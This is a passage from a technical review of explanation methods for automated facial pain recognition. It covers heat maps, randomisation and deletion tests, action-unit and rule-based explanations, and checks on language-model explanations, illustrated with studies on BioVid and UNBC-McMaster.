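None of these maps shows how a region moved. A red brow could mean that the brow was lowered or raised, or that it has a permanent crease. A red patch around the eyes could mean raised cheeks, tightened eyelids, closed eyes or a blink. These differences matter because narrowed eyes are the most common sign of pain, while a blink is not a sign of pain.

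The map would look the same whether the network responded to a lowered brow or to a shadow or skin texture in the same place. A nurse who sees a lowered brow under the red patch will probably assume that the lowering raised the score.

Heat maps also do not show how facial features interact or when they change. If a lowered brow raises the score only when the eyes are also narrowed, a map can mark both regions but cannot show that the brow's effect depends on the eyes. A map of a single frame cannot show whether the brow moved before the eyes or had been lowered all day.

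### One network for pain, disgust and happiness

In *Deep-learned faces of pain and emotions*, Weitz, Hassan and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to use heat maps to find out how a network separates pain from emotions. The article is based on Weitz's thesis, which gives more of the results. They started from VGG-Face, a network for recognising people, and retrained its last three layers to classify BioVid images as pain, disgust or happiness. They left the earlier layers unchanged, so the retrained layers had to use features that had been useful for telling people apart.

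All the heat maps come from the best of five test folds, in which the network classified 67% of the images correctly, compared with about 33% for guessing. Even in that fold, it classified 28% of the happy images as pain and 17% of the pain images as disgust. Its average accuracy over all five folds was 59%, compared with more than 99% on the training images, so it had largely memorised its training data.

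Weitz and colleagues used LRP to examine how the network confused pain and happiness. They chose two images of one person during painful heat. The network had classified the milder one as happiness and the stronger one as pain. On both maps the eyes, nose and mouth were red, and Weitz and colleagues suggest this overlap might explain the low accuracy. When they changed the settings to bring out negative relevance, the pain map had somewhat more blue around the nostrils and under the eyebrows.

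Two images of one person are very little evidence. The maps may also be similar for a simpler reason. Smiling and grimacing both change the eyes and mouth, and the maps show which parts of the face the network used, not what those parts looked like. Even a network that never confused the two expressions could therefore produce similar maps.

On one of the two pain images, LIME marked part of the neck as supporting the network's answer. For a pain image from UNBC-McMaster, an area of hair supported "pain" while parts of the face counted against it. The network may have used hair and neck, which would help explain its poor accuracy. But Weitz and colleagues had set LIME to show the five most important patches, and it shows five even if the fifth hardly matters. Readers would need the values behind the colours to tell a strong influence from a negligible one.

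The thesis applied seven methods to the same 16 images of four people. The next table summarises Weitz's reading of four of them.

| Method | Pain | Disgust | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Almost only the eye area | Eyes and nose | Eyes, extending to the mouth |
| Guided Grad-CAM, a finer-grained variant | Above the lashes and the nose | Nostrils and upper nose | Upper nose and cheeks |
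| LRP | Nose and eyes | Folds beside the nose | Eyes and lips |
| LIME | Forehead, mouth and parts of the eye area | Nose and upper cheeks | Nose, cheeks and eyes |

The descriptions agree fairly well for disgust and less well for pain. A reader would conclude from the Grad-CAM maps alone that the mouth played no part in recognising pain, but from the LIME maps alone that it did. The methods measure slightly different things, so their maps need not match exactly, but they can't all be a complete account of what the network used. The network also misclassified ten of the 16 images, so most of the maps explain wrong answers. Weitz calls this kind of heat map reading very subjective.

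The thesis compares the methods by two criteria from the inventors of Grad-CAM: maps for different classes should look different, and they should show fine detail. It concludes that guided Grad-CAM, LRP and LIME are the easiest to interpret. Both criteria concern how useful a map is to a viewer, so a map could meet both and still mark regions that the network ignored.

### Did the folds separate people?

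Weitz does not describe how the images were divided into folds, but they seem to have been split by person. The dataset has 276 pain images for each of 87 people. The best fold's test set has 4,692 pain images, which is exactly 17 × 276, whereas a random fifth of all the pain images would be about 4,802. The low test accuracy is further evidence of a split by person, because a network that had memorised its training images should have done much better on neighbouring frames from the same videos.

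The same fold's disgust and happiness images correspond to 15 people each. If Weitz split each class separately, the training set could have included disgust or happiness images of people whose pain images were in the test set. This would probably have lowered the accuracy, because the network could have learned to associate those people's faces with the wrong class.

The choice of images is a bigger concern. The pain images come from part A of BioVid, in which volunteers received heat in short trials. The disgust and happiness images come from part D, in which the same group looked at pictures for a minute at a time. Differences in posture, gaze or lighting between the two parts could have helped the network recognise pain without using the expression. This is an inference, since nobody seems to have tested it on this network. The network's modest accuracy shows that any such help was limited.

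Weitz also selected the pain images differently from the disgust and happiness images. For disgust and happiness, the thesis describes picking by hand the frames in which the person showed the emotion. The pain images seem to be complete clips, because each person contributed 138 frames per pain level and *PainFormer* (2025), a more recent pain recognition system, reports 138 frames in one BioVid clip. If so, the 24,012 pain images come from only 174 clips, many of which probably show faces that barely reacted.

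A network trained on this mixture could learn to classify faces without a clear emotion as pain. That would explain why it classified some happy faces as pain, if most of those had only faint smiles. Weitz offers another explanation, that some faces in the pain class looked more like smiles than like pain. Running the network on resting faces from both parts of BioVid would help decide between these explanations. If it classified resting faces from part A as pain and those from part D as something else, it would be relying on features of the recording. If it classified both as pain, it would be treating the lack of an expression as a sign of pain.

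### Measuring how much relevance falls in the right place

Looking at a handful of maps makes it easy to notice the convincing ones. Rieger and colleagues replaced this with a measurement. They trained a network to detect eight pain-related action units and drew a box on each face around the region where the unit should be visible, for example around the brows for AU4. After calculating an LRP map, they divided the positive relevance inside the box by all the positive relevance in the image:

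μ = positive relevance inside the box ÷ positive relevance in the whole image

If a map has a total positive relevance of 10 and 4 of that lies inside the brow box, μ is 0.4. The other 60% of the evidence for a lowered brow comes from elsewhere, such as the mouth or the background.

The training images showed posed expressions from two datasets, CK+ and the Actor Study. Rieger and colleagues also tested the network on UNBC-McMaster, which shows people in real pain. The table gives the average μ for each dataset. Its last two columns show how many UNBC-McMaster images went into the average and how well the network detected the unit there.

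| Action unit | μ, Actor Study | μ, CK+ | μ, UNBC-McMaster | Images, UNBC-McMaster | F1, UNBC-McMaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AU4, brow lowering | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 291 | 0.19 |
| AU6, cheek raising | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 1,740 | 0.43 |
| AU7, eyelid tightening | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 1,439 | 0.38 |
| AU9, nose wrinkling | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 213 | 0.09 |
| AU10, upper lip raising | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 7 | 0.02 |
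| AU25, lips parting | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 738 | 0.34 |
| AU26, jaw dropping | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 33 | 0.03 |
| AU27, mouth stretching | 0.49 | 0.34 | – | – | – |

Only six of the 23 averages are above 0.5. In some images where the network correctly detected a lowered brow (AU4), much of the relevance lay on the white background below the face. Yet on the Actor Study, the network had scored higher than OpenFace did in an earlier test on all seven action units they shared, with an F1 of 0.68 against 0.42 for AU4. Rieger and colleagues conclude that good detection scores are not enough, and suspect that the network had overfitted or the training images were biased.

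The meaning of a μ of 0.5 depends on the size of the box, which Rieger and colleagues do not report. Their images measure 112 by 112 pixels, so a brow box of 80 by 20 pixels would cover about 13% of the image, and relevance spread evenly over the whole image would give a μ of 0.13. A μ of 0.5 would be almost four times that, so relevance would clearly be concentrated on the brow. If the box covered half the image, a μ of 0.5 would show no concentration at all. Boxes for different action units probably differ in size too, so a μ of 0.57 for the eyelids is not necessarily better than 0.35 for the lips. Dividing μ by the box's share of the image would make the values comparable.

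The averages also include only correct detections. Nose wrinkling has the best μ on UNBC-McMaster, 0.69, but its F1 there is 0.09. If the 213 images in the average are all of the network's correct detections of this unit, an F1 of 0.09 means it also made roughly 4,300 errors among 9,313 images. The average leaves out the maps for false alarms, which a nurse using this detector might see more often than the maps for correct detections.

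Some of the averages are based on very little video. The value for upper lip raising on UNBC-McMaster comes from seven images, or about a quarter of a second at 30 frames per second. Even the 213 images of nose wrinkling would amount to only about seven seconds, possibly from a few patients.

Evidence of a movement can also appear outside its box. People who lower their brows in pain often narrow their eyes as well, so a network could correctly detect a lowered brow (AU4) from the eyes. Its μ for AU4 would then fall even if its map were perfectly faithful. Relying on the eyes might be sensible for estimating pain, but it would be a poor way to detect a lowered brow, because the network would make mistakes whenever the brow moved alone.

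Gaya-Morey, Ramis-Guarinos and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Human-like Similarities of Automatic Facial Expression Recognition*, made a similar comparison on a larger scale. They trained 12 different networks to recognise six posed emotions, with no person in both the training and test folds. They averaged the LIME maps for each network and emotion, then compared each average with the facial regions linked to that emotion in FACS-based descriptions.

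Their main measure was the area shared by the map and the expected region, divided by the total area the two cover. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The average was 0.25, which means that two regions of equal size would share 40% of their area. The best network reached 0.31 and the worst 0.21.

Networks with similar designs also produced similar maps. For most emotions, networks with few layers trained only on faces formed one group, and networks with more layers that had first learned to recognise everyday objects formed another. A heat map can therefore reflect the choice of network as well as the expression. None of the emotions was pain, so the exact figures may not apply to pain.

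### Tests of faithfulness

A low μ may mean that the network used the wrong part of the image and the map shows this faithfully, or that the network used the right part and the map is wrong. Comparing maps with the regions that experts expect cannot distinguish these cases. To test whether a map is faithful, researchers have to change the network or the image and observe the effect.

In the randomisation test, researchers replace the network's trained weights with random numbers, one layer at a time or all at once, and draw the map again. The network has lost everything it learned about pain, so a faithful map should change completely. If the eyes and mouth are still red, the method was probably tracing the strong edges in the photograph. The test comes from *Sanity checks for saliency maps*, which newer work on face recognition such as *FAME* (2026) still cites.

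This test would have been useful for the deconvnet method in Weitz's thesis. Its maps showed clearly recognisable faces but no visible difference between important and unimportant regions, and such maps could come from a network that had learned nothing.

In a related test, researchers randomly shuffle the "pain" and "no pain" labels across the images and train a new network on them. A large network can memorise even random labels for a small dataset. If the new network's maps look as convincing as the original's, their appearance is no evidence that the original network learned to recognise pain. Passing either test is only a minimum requirement, since a map can change with the weights and still mark the wrong regions.

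The deletion test checks a heat map by covering parts of the image and measuring how the network's output changes. Suppose the network gives a face a pain score of 0.8. When researchers cover the tenth of the face that the map marks as most important, the score falls to 0.3. When they cover randomly chosen parts of the face of the same size, the score stays around 0.7. The marked region therefore mattered more than most others. If both kinds of covering lowered the score equally, researchers would have learned nothing about this network from the map. The comparison patches should lie on the face, because covering a plain wall would make almost any map look good.

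Arbabzadah and colleagues ran a simple test of this kind for happiness. They retrained two networks on 1,111 photographs to predict how happy a face would look to people, and the LRP maps marked the mouth, cheeks and eyebrows. They then covered the mouth, one eye or both eyes on an example face. Covering the mouth was the only change that markedly lowered the happiness score in both networks, and covering the eyes sometimes raised it. This supports the red patch over the mouth, but they did not report covering the cheeks or eyebrows and showed the result for only one face.

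Covering facial features with skin colour in a deletion test avoids the hard edges that a patch in another colour creates, which the network might react to. The main weakness of deletion tests is that a face without a mouth is unlike anything in the training data, so a lower score may partly reflect how odd the picture looks. Repeating the test with different fillings, such as skin colour, blur or the same person's resting face, would show how much this matters. It would also make comparisons between methods fairer, because LIME builds its maps by greying out patches and so has an advantage in any deletion test that uses grey.

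Covering one region at a time can also miss signs that are redundant. In network B from the LIME example, covering only the brow leaves the score at 0.8, although the network uses the brow when the mouth is hidden. Researchers can address this by also covering combinations of regions, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of regions.

A deletion test could have shown whether Rieger and colleagues' network used the white background that LRP marked as relevant. If changing the background altered the network's detection of a lowered brow, the map was right and the network had a serious fault. Otherwise, LRP had put the relevance in the wrong place.

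Both kinds of test need only a trained network and some images, not new patients or pain labels, so a small dataset does not justify omitting them. A dataset of 25 people can show that a method gives unfaithful maps for a particular network. It is less useful for estimating how often the maps would be unfaithful for other patients. Even a faithful map may change after the network is retrained.

### Heat maps of pain in 2025 and 2026

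*PainFormer* reached 76% accuracy in distinguishing the strongest heat stimulus in BioVid from no pain, using ordinary video of people it had not trained on. Its maps show attention weights, which determine how strongly the network combines information from different parts of the picture. In an example frame, the weights were highest between the eyebrows, with a second area on the chin. The paper treats both as places where pain shows, but reports no randomisation or deletion test.

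The attention weights come from the part of the system that turns each frame into 160 numbers. A separate network combines the numbers from all 138 frames and decides whether the clip shows pain. That network may not have used the information from the chin, and the heat map would look the same. Covering the chin in every frame and running the whole system again would directly test whether the chin affects the decision.

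*PainFormer* also includes maps for thermal images, with high attention around the eyes and beside the mouth. According to the paper, these areas were brighter and therefore warmer, so temperature may have influenced the network more than expression did. This explanation is plausible, but another network had generated the thermal images from ordinary video, so their brightness was an estimate rather than a measurement of temperature.

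Sankoh, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Facial Pain Assessment Using Dual-Attention CNN*, report 90% accuracy in classifying BioVid images into five levels of pain. Their Grad-CAM and gradient maps of example faces highlight the mouth, eyes and forehead, which the researchers take as confirmation that the network uses clinically meaningful regions. They report neither a randomisation test nor a deletion test.

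It is also unclear what Sankoh and colleagues' maps explain. They describe the labels as PSPI scores from 0 to 10, whereas BioVid's usual labels are heat levels. If the labels are PSPI scores, the maps fit them badly. For one of the milder pain classes, the map highlights the lower face, but the only lower-face movement that counts towards PSPI is a raised upper lip. The network may have used the mouth because the mouth tends to move with the brow and eyes, or the maps may not accurately show what the network used.

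The network reduces each 64 by 64 pixel image to an 8 by 8 grid before classifying it. If Sankoh and colleagues drew their Grad-CAM maps from that grid, as is usual, each cell covers an eighth of the image's width and height. An eyebrow and the eyelid below it could easily share a cell, in which case the map could not show which of them affected the classification.

Sankoh and colleagues also compare their maps with those of PainXception, an older network whose highlighted areas are more spread out. They regard the tighter focus of their own maps as a sign of better interpretability. But pain often involves the brow, eyes and mouth together, so a network that uses all three should produce a spread-out map. Covering the highlighted areas in the 1,160 test images would have shown whether the tighter maps were also more faithful.

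## Explaining through action units, rules and sentences

A two-step system can explain its estimate by listing the movements it detected, such as "brow lowered, eyelids tightened, lips parted". This suits clinicians because they can check each item by looking at the patient. Unlike a heat map, the list names movements and not just places. Nurses already know the terms, since observation scales such as the Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool include a lowered brow and tightly shut eyes. If an item is wrong, someone can delete it and recalculate the score.

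However, the second step has no other information about the face, so a mistake in the first step becomes a false reason in the second. In the test by Lautenbacher and colleagues, for example, most of FaceReader's reports of closed eyes were wrong. Suppose a detector with the same fault processes video of a resident whose brow is always lowered, and mistakes a blink for closed eyes. The explanation would be "brow lowered, eyes closed". It would be faithful, since the second step used both items, but neither would be a sign of pain.

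Even this much faithfulness is guaranteed only if the second step really does use the list and nothing else.

### A graph of eight action units

Wang and colleagues' system, GraphAU-Pain, classifies single video frames as no pain, mild pain or obvious pain. An image network extracts features from 36 positions in each frame. The system turns these into eight sets of numbers, one for each action unit, and links each unit to the three whose numbers are most similar to its own. The linked units form a graph and exchange information, so evidence of raised cheeks can influence how the system represents a wrinkled nose.

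On UNBC-McMaster, GraphAU-Pain reached an accuracy of 87.61% and an average F1 of 66.21%.

| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pain | 93.35% | 92.85% | 93.10% |
| Mild pain | 49.96% | 52.48% | 51.19% |
| Obvious pain | 58.14% | 51.02% | 54.35% |

The accuracy is less impressive than it looks. If it is the share of frames classified correctly, the recall values imply that about 87% of the test frames showed no pain. A program that always answered "no pain" would then have been about 87% accurate, but its average F1 would have been only about 31%, so F1 is a better measure of what the system learned. The system found about half of the frames with mild or obvious pain.

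The paper does not describe how the researchers split the data, but the 87% is also a clue to that. About 82% of frames in the whole dataset show no pain. A random sample of thousands of frames would hardly ever differ from that by five percentage points, so the test frames probably came from particular videos or people. It is unclear whether any test patient also appeared in the training data.

The list of eight units has a large gap as an explanation. It contains AU1, AU2, AU4, AU6, AU9, AU12, AU25 and AU26, but not AU7, AU10 or AU43, which also affect the PSPI score that the system learns to predict. For the woman whose arm the carer lifted, the list could include her lowered brow and parted lips, but not her tightened eyelids, which contribute 2 of her 5 PSPI points.

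The system might still use her eyelids, because its pain classifier uses 72 numbers that are separate from the list. Half of them summarise the graph, and the other half combine action-unit features with features of the whole face. A separate calculation estimates whether each action unit is present, and Wang and colleagues used it only in an earlier round of training. Tightened eyelids could therefore raise the pain estimate without appearing in any explanation. The later training on pain may also have changed the action-unit features, so they may no longer represent the units they are named after.

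Wang and colleagues tested whether the graph improves the estimates. When they removed the exchange of information between units, average F1 fell from 66.2% to 40.3%. A plain image network scored 35.2%, but its precision for obvious pain was only 2.5%, about as good as picking frames at random, so it may have trained badly. These comparisons concern only the system as a whole. To find which movements led to a particular estimate, researchers would have to remove one unit at a time and see whether the estimate changed.

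### Removing one unit at a time

Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on UNBC-McMaster in *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*. Their system converts a face into one number between 0 and 1 for each action unit, and its pain classifier uses only those numbers. Setting a number to 0 removes that unit. Training penalizes the system if removing a PSPI unit fails to lower the pain output, or if removing any other unit changes it. The researchers tested the system on each patient after training it on the other 24.

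They then measured how closely the units the classifier relied on matched the six in the PSPI formula, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.57 with the penalties and only 0.08 without them. The penalties slightly lowered average AUROC, from 0.83 to 0.79.

Without penalties, the classifier relied mostly on units outside the PSPI formula and was slightly more accurate, even though the labels came directly from that formula and the classifier could read a number for each named unit. The most likely reason is that numbers named after other units also carried information about the pain-related ones. If so, a list of the units that the classifier used would have been misleading, even though it had no other input. The same problem could arise in any two-step system.

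The higher agreement does not make the explanation valid, because the training pushes the system to match whatever list of units the researchers supply. In a second experiment, on emotions, Huynh and colleagues shuffled which units belonged to which emotion. The trained system agreed better with the shuffled list (0.71) than with the original one (0.44). Similarly, a system trained to follow PSPI would produce explanations that match PSPI even where PSPI measures pain incorrectly. The second penalty even discourages the system from responding to an open mouth, which best distinguished pain from disgust in the 2013 experiment by Kunz and colleagues.

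### Learning rules from coded video

The second step can learn explicit rules instead of using a fixed formula or a network. Finzel and colleagues used such rules to separate pain from disgust. Their 37 pain sequences and 93 disgust sequences came from an experiment with magnetic stimulation of the brain, and human coders had marked the action units. The researchers kept only data on which several coders agreed, so they learned the rules from much cleaner lists of action units than a detector would produce on a ward.

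Each movement becomes a fact with a start, an end and, where FACS grades it, an intensity. A coder might record AU4 from frame 30 to frame 95 at intensity 3, and AU43 from frame 60 to frame 98. The program works out which of the 13 possible time relations defined by the computer scientist James Allen holds between each pair of movements. Here AU4 *overlaps* AU43, because the brow drops first, the eyes close while it is still down, and they stay closed after it has relaxed.

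Small differences in coding can change the relation between two action units. If a second coder marked the brow as relaxing at frame 99 instead of 95, the eye closure would fall within the brow movement, and AU4 would *contain* AU43 instead of overlapping it. Four frames are about an eighth of a second, and the usual FACS agreement formula does not account for such differences.

The researchers learned their rules by inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Their program, Aleph, starts with one pain sequence and writes the most specific rule possible, listing every known fact about that sequence. It then searches for a more general rule, sets aside the pain sequences that rule covers, and starts again with one of the remaining sequences. The researchers repeated the process with disgust as the positive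 class.

They give two examples of rules for pain:

- The sequence contains AU4, AU6 and AU7.
- AU4 overlaps AU43.

The first rule depends only on which movements occurred. It would not apply to the woman in the clip, because she lowered her brow and tightened her eyelids but did not raise her cheeks, so another rule would have to cover her. If her cheeks had risen as well, the system could explain its answer by filling in the rule: "pain, because the brow lowered at frame 30, the eyelids tightened at frame 41 and the cheeks rose at frame 44". A nurse could check each part against the video.

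Rules based on which movements occurred made no errors, but the paper describes no test on sequences held back from training. Aleph adds rules until it covers as many positive examples as it can, and a rule can be specific enough to fit a single sequence. Perfect accuracy on the training data is therefore close to what the method is designed to produce.

The first example rule would probably have exceptions in a larger dataset, because narrowed eyes with a lowered brow are common in disgust too. Even with no exceptions among 93 independent disgust sequences, about 3% of all such sequences could still be exceptions. The true figure could be higher, because Aleph found the rule by searching the same data for one without exceptions.

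Automatic detection would add errors. At FaceReader's recall for the three units, it would find all of them in at most 15% of the sequences where they occur together, and in about 3% if it missed each one independently. Its many false reports of closed eyes could also make the second rule apply wrongly to someone who frowned and blinked.

### Contrasting pain with the nearest case of disgust

A rule explains why a sequence was classified as pain, but a nurse may want to know why it was not classified as disgust. Finzel and colleagues explain this through the differences between the pain sequence and a *near miss*, the disgust sequence most similar to it. They chose real sequences because an artificially altered one might show an expression that no face would make.

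They measured similarity with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features that two sequences share by the number of different features in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

Each feature combines an action unit with its intensity and a count of how often it has occurred. Suppose every movement in the following invented example occurs once:

| Sequence | Features | Shared with pain | In both together | Jaccard index |
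|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | AU4 at 3, AU6 at 2, AU7 at 3 | – | – | – |
| Disgust A | AU4 at 3, AU7 at 3, AU9 at 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Disgust B | AU4 at 3, AU9 at 4, AU10 at 3 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

Disgust A, the near miss, differs from the pain sequence in two features, so the explanation would be "pain rather than disgust, because the cheeks rose and the nose did not wrinkle". Disgust B is a *far miss*, the least similar example, which differs in four features.

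The contrast depends heavily on exact grades. If the coder had graded the brow in Disgust A as 4 instead of 3, the program would treat the two grades as different features. The Jaccard index would fall to 0.2, both disgust sequences would be equally similar to the pain sequence, and the contrast with Disgust A would grow from two features to four.

The next table shows the average number of features in the contrasts. The second measure, the overlap coefficient, is the number of shared features divided by the size of the smaller set.

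| Features compared | Similarity measure | Near miss | Far miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action units used by the rules | Jaccard | 4.52 | 6.72 |
| Action units used by the rules | Overlap | 4.65 | 6.21 |
| All action units | Jaccard | 7.92 | 18.92 |
| All action units | Overlap | 8.69 | 12.33 |
| All timing relations | Jaccard | 50.68 | 99.88 |
| All timing relations | Overlap | 69.76 | 57.49 |

With the Jaccard index and the features used by the rules, near misses gave contrasts of 4.52 features and far misses gave 6.72. Shorter explanations are easier to read, but near misses give them largely by definition, since similar sequences tend to have fewer differences. The paper concludes that near misses gave shorter contrasts in every setting, but the last row is an exception. The longer contrasts there may arise because the overlap coefficient reaches its maximum whenever one set contains the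 other, no matter how many extra features the larger set has.

A near miss also depends on who is in the dataset. The comparison may be between one person's pain and another person's disgust, so it can include differences in how expressive the two people are. Adding a few disgust sequences could change the near miss, and therefore the reasons, even if the rule that classified the pain sequence stayed the same. Even in the existing data, there was often more than one possible contrast, with an average of 1.75 equally similar near misses for each pain or disgust sequence.

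### Does timing separate pain from disgust?

The timing rules covered every pain sequence but only 42 of the 93 disgust sequences, leaving the other 51 with no timing rule to serve as an explanation. The reported accuracy for disgust is higher than this coverage, at 60.76%. That figure matches (42 + 37) ÷ 130, which also counts the 37 pain sequences that the disgust rules correctly left out.

The researchers could not find any near misses based on timing, because the rules for pain and disgust had no timing relations in common. They count this in favour of timing, but the way Aleph learns could produce the same result. Suppose "AU4 overlaps AU43" is a complete rule for pain. That relation must then be absent from every disgust sequence, or the rule would cover a negative example. A useful rule for disgust therefore cannot contain it. If most timing rules contain a single relation, the rules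 for pain and disgust will almost certainly have none in common.

Overfitting is another possible reason, because there are many relations to choose from. If coders track 20 action units, the 190 pairs give 2,470 candidate relations. Suppose timing is unrelated to whether someone feels pain or disgust, and each relation occurs by chance in 3% of sequences, independently of the others.

A given relation then has about a 9.9% probability of occurring in at least 3 of 37 pain sequences and about a 5.9% probability of occurring in none of 93 disgust sequences. Multiplying these gives about 0.58%, so roughly 14 of the 2,470 relations would meet both conditions. Each would look like a perfect sign of pain, and about 27 of the 37 pain sequences would contain at least one of them. If two pain sequences were enough to support a rule, about 44 relations would qualify, and about 35 of the pain sequences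 would contain at least one.

This calculation shows what could happen by chance, but it does not match the actual results. Under the same assumptions, more than 400 relations would occur in at least three disgust sequences and no pain sequences, easily enough to cover all 93. The actual timing rules covered fewer than half. One possible reason is that a timing rule needs a pair of movements, so it cannot cover a face that shows only one.

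Two tests that need no new recordings could help distinguish a real difference in timing from overfitting. The researchers could learn the rules from some of the people and test them on the others. They could also shuffle the pain and disgust labels and run Aleph again. If the shuffled data also gave timing rules that covered nearly all the sequences labelled pain, the original rules would be very weak evidence about pain.

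Finzel and colleagues caution that their explanations may not generalise, but argue that inductive logic programming suits small datasets and medical decisions because people can read the rules it produces. This is an advantage because a clinician can reject an implausible rule before anyone uses it, but can't check millions of network weights this way.

But readable rules protect against chance findings only if the search is small or somebody knows which rules are implausible. "AU4 overlaps AU43" sounds reasonable, but so would many relations that arose by chance. Limiting the search in advance would help more. Researchers could choose the units based on earlier studies, before looking at their own sequences. The six PSPI units, for example, form 15 pairs and 195 possible relations, so under the same assumptions about one rule for pain would look perfect by chance, instead of 14.

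### What written explanations learn from

Language models can explain a score in sentences, which take less training to read than a list of action units. They can also write convincing sentences about movements that had no effect on the score, depending partly on the text they learn from.

The closest example for clinical video concerns Parkinson's disease, which can reduce facial movement. In *TraMP-LLaMA*, Duan, Whone and colleagues (2026) collected descriptions of 2,811 clips of people smiling, frowning, squeezing their eyes shut, clenching their teeth or sitting at rest. Clinicians chose which parts of the face to describe. Annotators recorded what each part did before, during and after an action, and software assembled their notes into sentences. The language model GPT-4o improved the wording without seeing the videos, and clinical experts checked the result.

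The training descriptions were carefully prepared and leave out any judgement of severity, but they record what a person saw in the clip, not what led a model to its score. In TraMP-LLaMA, a separate part of the system calculates the severity score without using the language model. The two parts share some information about the face, but nothing makes them rely on the same movements, so even an accurate description of the clip could misstate the reasons for the score.

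When Duan and colleagues let the text training change the shared features instead of keeping the two separate, the average correlation between predicted and clinical severity fell from 0.57 to 0.44, and the text also got worse.

Duan and colleagues judged TraMP-LLaMA's text by its similarity to the experts' descriptions, using clips of 11 people who were not in the training data. On BERTScore, which compares the meaning of words, TraMP-LLaMA scored 67.39%, against 66.89% for the general video model on which it was based. Such measures can miss clinically important errors. For example, "His cheeks are raised" and "his cheeks are neutral" share three of their four words but describe different faces. Duan and colleagues report that the system sometimes leaves out parts of the face or invents details, especially when movements are subtle.

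Some emotion recognition systems connect their text more closely to action units. *TAG* (2026) warns that fluent explanations are often only weakly tied to what the image shows, and trains its model to base its reasoning on action units. *Facial-R1* (2025) reports the highest score among the systems it compares in a GPT-based evaluation of their reasoning. A high score means that the text reads well to another language model, but it is not evidence that the movements described in the text determined the answer.

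### Checking sentences against the model's grounds

Automatic checks can catch many factual errors. Ding, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Pain Reassessment from Pulse Waveforms with Language Model Explanations*, estimated pain from a pulse sensor instead of the face. A language model then used a card of evidence to write three sentences about each estimate. The card included the current score, the alarm threshold, any earlier score, the pulse rate and the signal quality. Across 2,905 patients, 94.7% of the texts passed the automatic checks after at most one revision.

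The checks compared the text with the card. They could catch a wrong number or a claim that the score had risen when it had fallen, but not a false reason for the score, because the card does not contain the reasons. The main prediction models take 3,098 numbers as input, and the pulse rate on the card was not selected for its effect on the estimate. Ding and colleagues state that the measurements on the card provide context and do not show what drove the score. Human readers have not yet reviewed the texts.

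A stricter check is to remove a stated reason from the model and see what changes. Huynh and colleagues did this with the text from their emotion system. They first trained a small language model to name the active action units, then set one unit at a time to 0. The text stopped mentioning the removed unit in only 6% of cases, apparently because the language model had learned which units people usually mention together. When they made it hard for the language model to name an inactive unit, the figure rose to 62%. They did not test the written explanations on pain, and there seems to be no published test of this kind for written explanations of pain in human faces.

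Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, used 484 photographs of sheep and a veterinary scale that describes how a sheep's eyes, ears and nose change in pain. Their first system compared each part of the face with written descriptions from the scale, such as "ears rotated backward", and produced fluent sentences naming clinical signs. Its internal weights also suggested that it used the descriptions. But removing a whole description changed its output by only about 0.0001, when typical outputs ranged from about 1 to 10, so the system was estimating pain from the image alone.

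The researchers then built a version whose pain classifier could use only eight scores, one for each named state of the eyes, ears or nose. Its agreement with the pain labels, measured by kappa, was 0.524, compared with 0.578 for the first system and 0.609 for a plain image model, although the results varied considerably between test folds. The scores now determined the pain estimate, but pain accuracy could not show whether they matched their names. When the researchers trained the same version without labels for the individual states, kappa hardly changed, at 0.528, but the share of states it named correctly fell from 80% to 11%, making its explanations meaningless.

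Even with those labels, rare states caused false explanations. The most severe nose shape, a strong sign of pain, occurred only once among 1,941 labelled parts of faces. In 12 test photographs that Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán examined, the system reported this shape for 6 of the 11 visible noses. All six were relaxed, and in each case the system counted the "severe" shape as evidence *against* pain. It had probably learned some visual feature of comfortable sheep and mislabelled it. One written explanation listed a strongly tense muzzle among its reasons for "no pain". The estimate was correct and the explanation accurately reported the score that the classifier had used, but a farmer looking at the sheep would have seen a relaxed muzzle.

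## Testing models and explanations on other patients

A hospital that installs a pain model will use it on patients the developers never filmed. The model may be less accurate on these patients, and its explanations may reflect peculiarities of the few people it learned from. Researchers can check for this by retraining the model on a different selection of the same people, and by testing it on another dataset and on groups missing from the training data.

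### Retraining on resampled people

The ideal test of stability would be to film another 25 patients, train the model again and see whether its explanations change. Resampling imitates this with the patients already in the dataset. Researchers pick one of the 25 at random, return that patient to the pool and repeat until they have made 25 picks. Some patients come up several times and others not at all, so a resample contains about 16 different people on average. The researchers train a new model on all the clips of the chosen patients, repeat the resampling and training perhaps 100 times, and compare the explanations.

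Each patient has a (24 ÷ 25)^25, or about 36%, chance of being left out of a resample. Any cue that only that patient shows is left out too.

| Patients who show the cue | Calculation | Resamples without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 25 | (24 ÷ 25)^25 | 36% |
| 2 of 25 | (23 ÷ 25)^25 | 12% |
| 3 of 25 | (22 ÷ 25)^25 | 4% |
| 4 of 25 | (21 ÷ 25)^25 | 1% |

If the original model's heat maps depend on a cue from one patient, more than a third of the retrained models will have been trained without it, and their maps should look different. *Pain Intensity Estimation by a Self-Taught Selection of Histograms of Topographical Features* (2015) describes such a cue. Its system, trained on UNBC-McMaster, misclassified particular people's blinks as pain, as an earlier system had. A heat map highlighting those people's eyes would have looked sensible, because closed eyes count towards PSPI.

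Each model should explain only clips of patients it did not train on. With 100 resamples, each patient is left out of about 36, so about 36 models can explain the same clip without having trained on that patient.

Researchers also need a measure of agreement. A simple way to start is to add up the relevance in each named region of the face, such as the brow, eyes, nose, cheeks and mouth. Pirie, Ferreira and colleagues already use regions to explain estimates of pain in newborns. Researchers should probably then report how often two retrained models rank the same region first. Suppose that for one clip 21 of the 36 models rank the eyes first, 11 the mouth and 4 the brow. Two of these models picked at random would agree 43% of the time. A nurse sees the output of only one model, so she couldn't know that another group of patients could easily have led to a different explanation.

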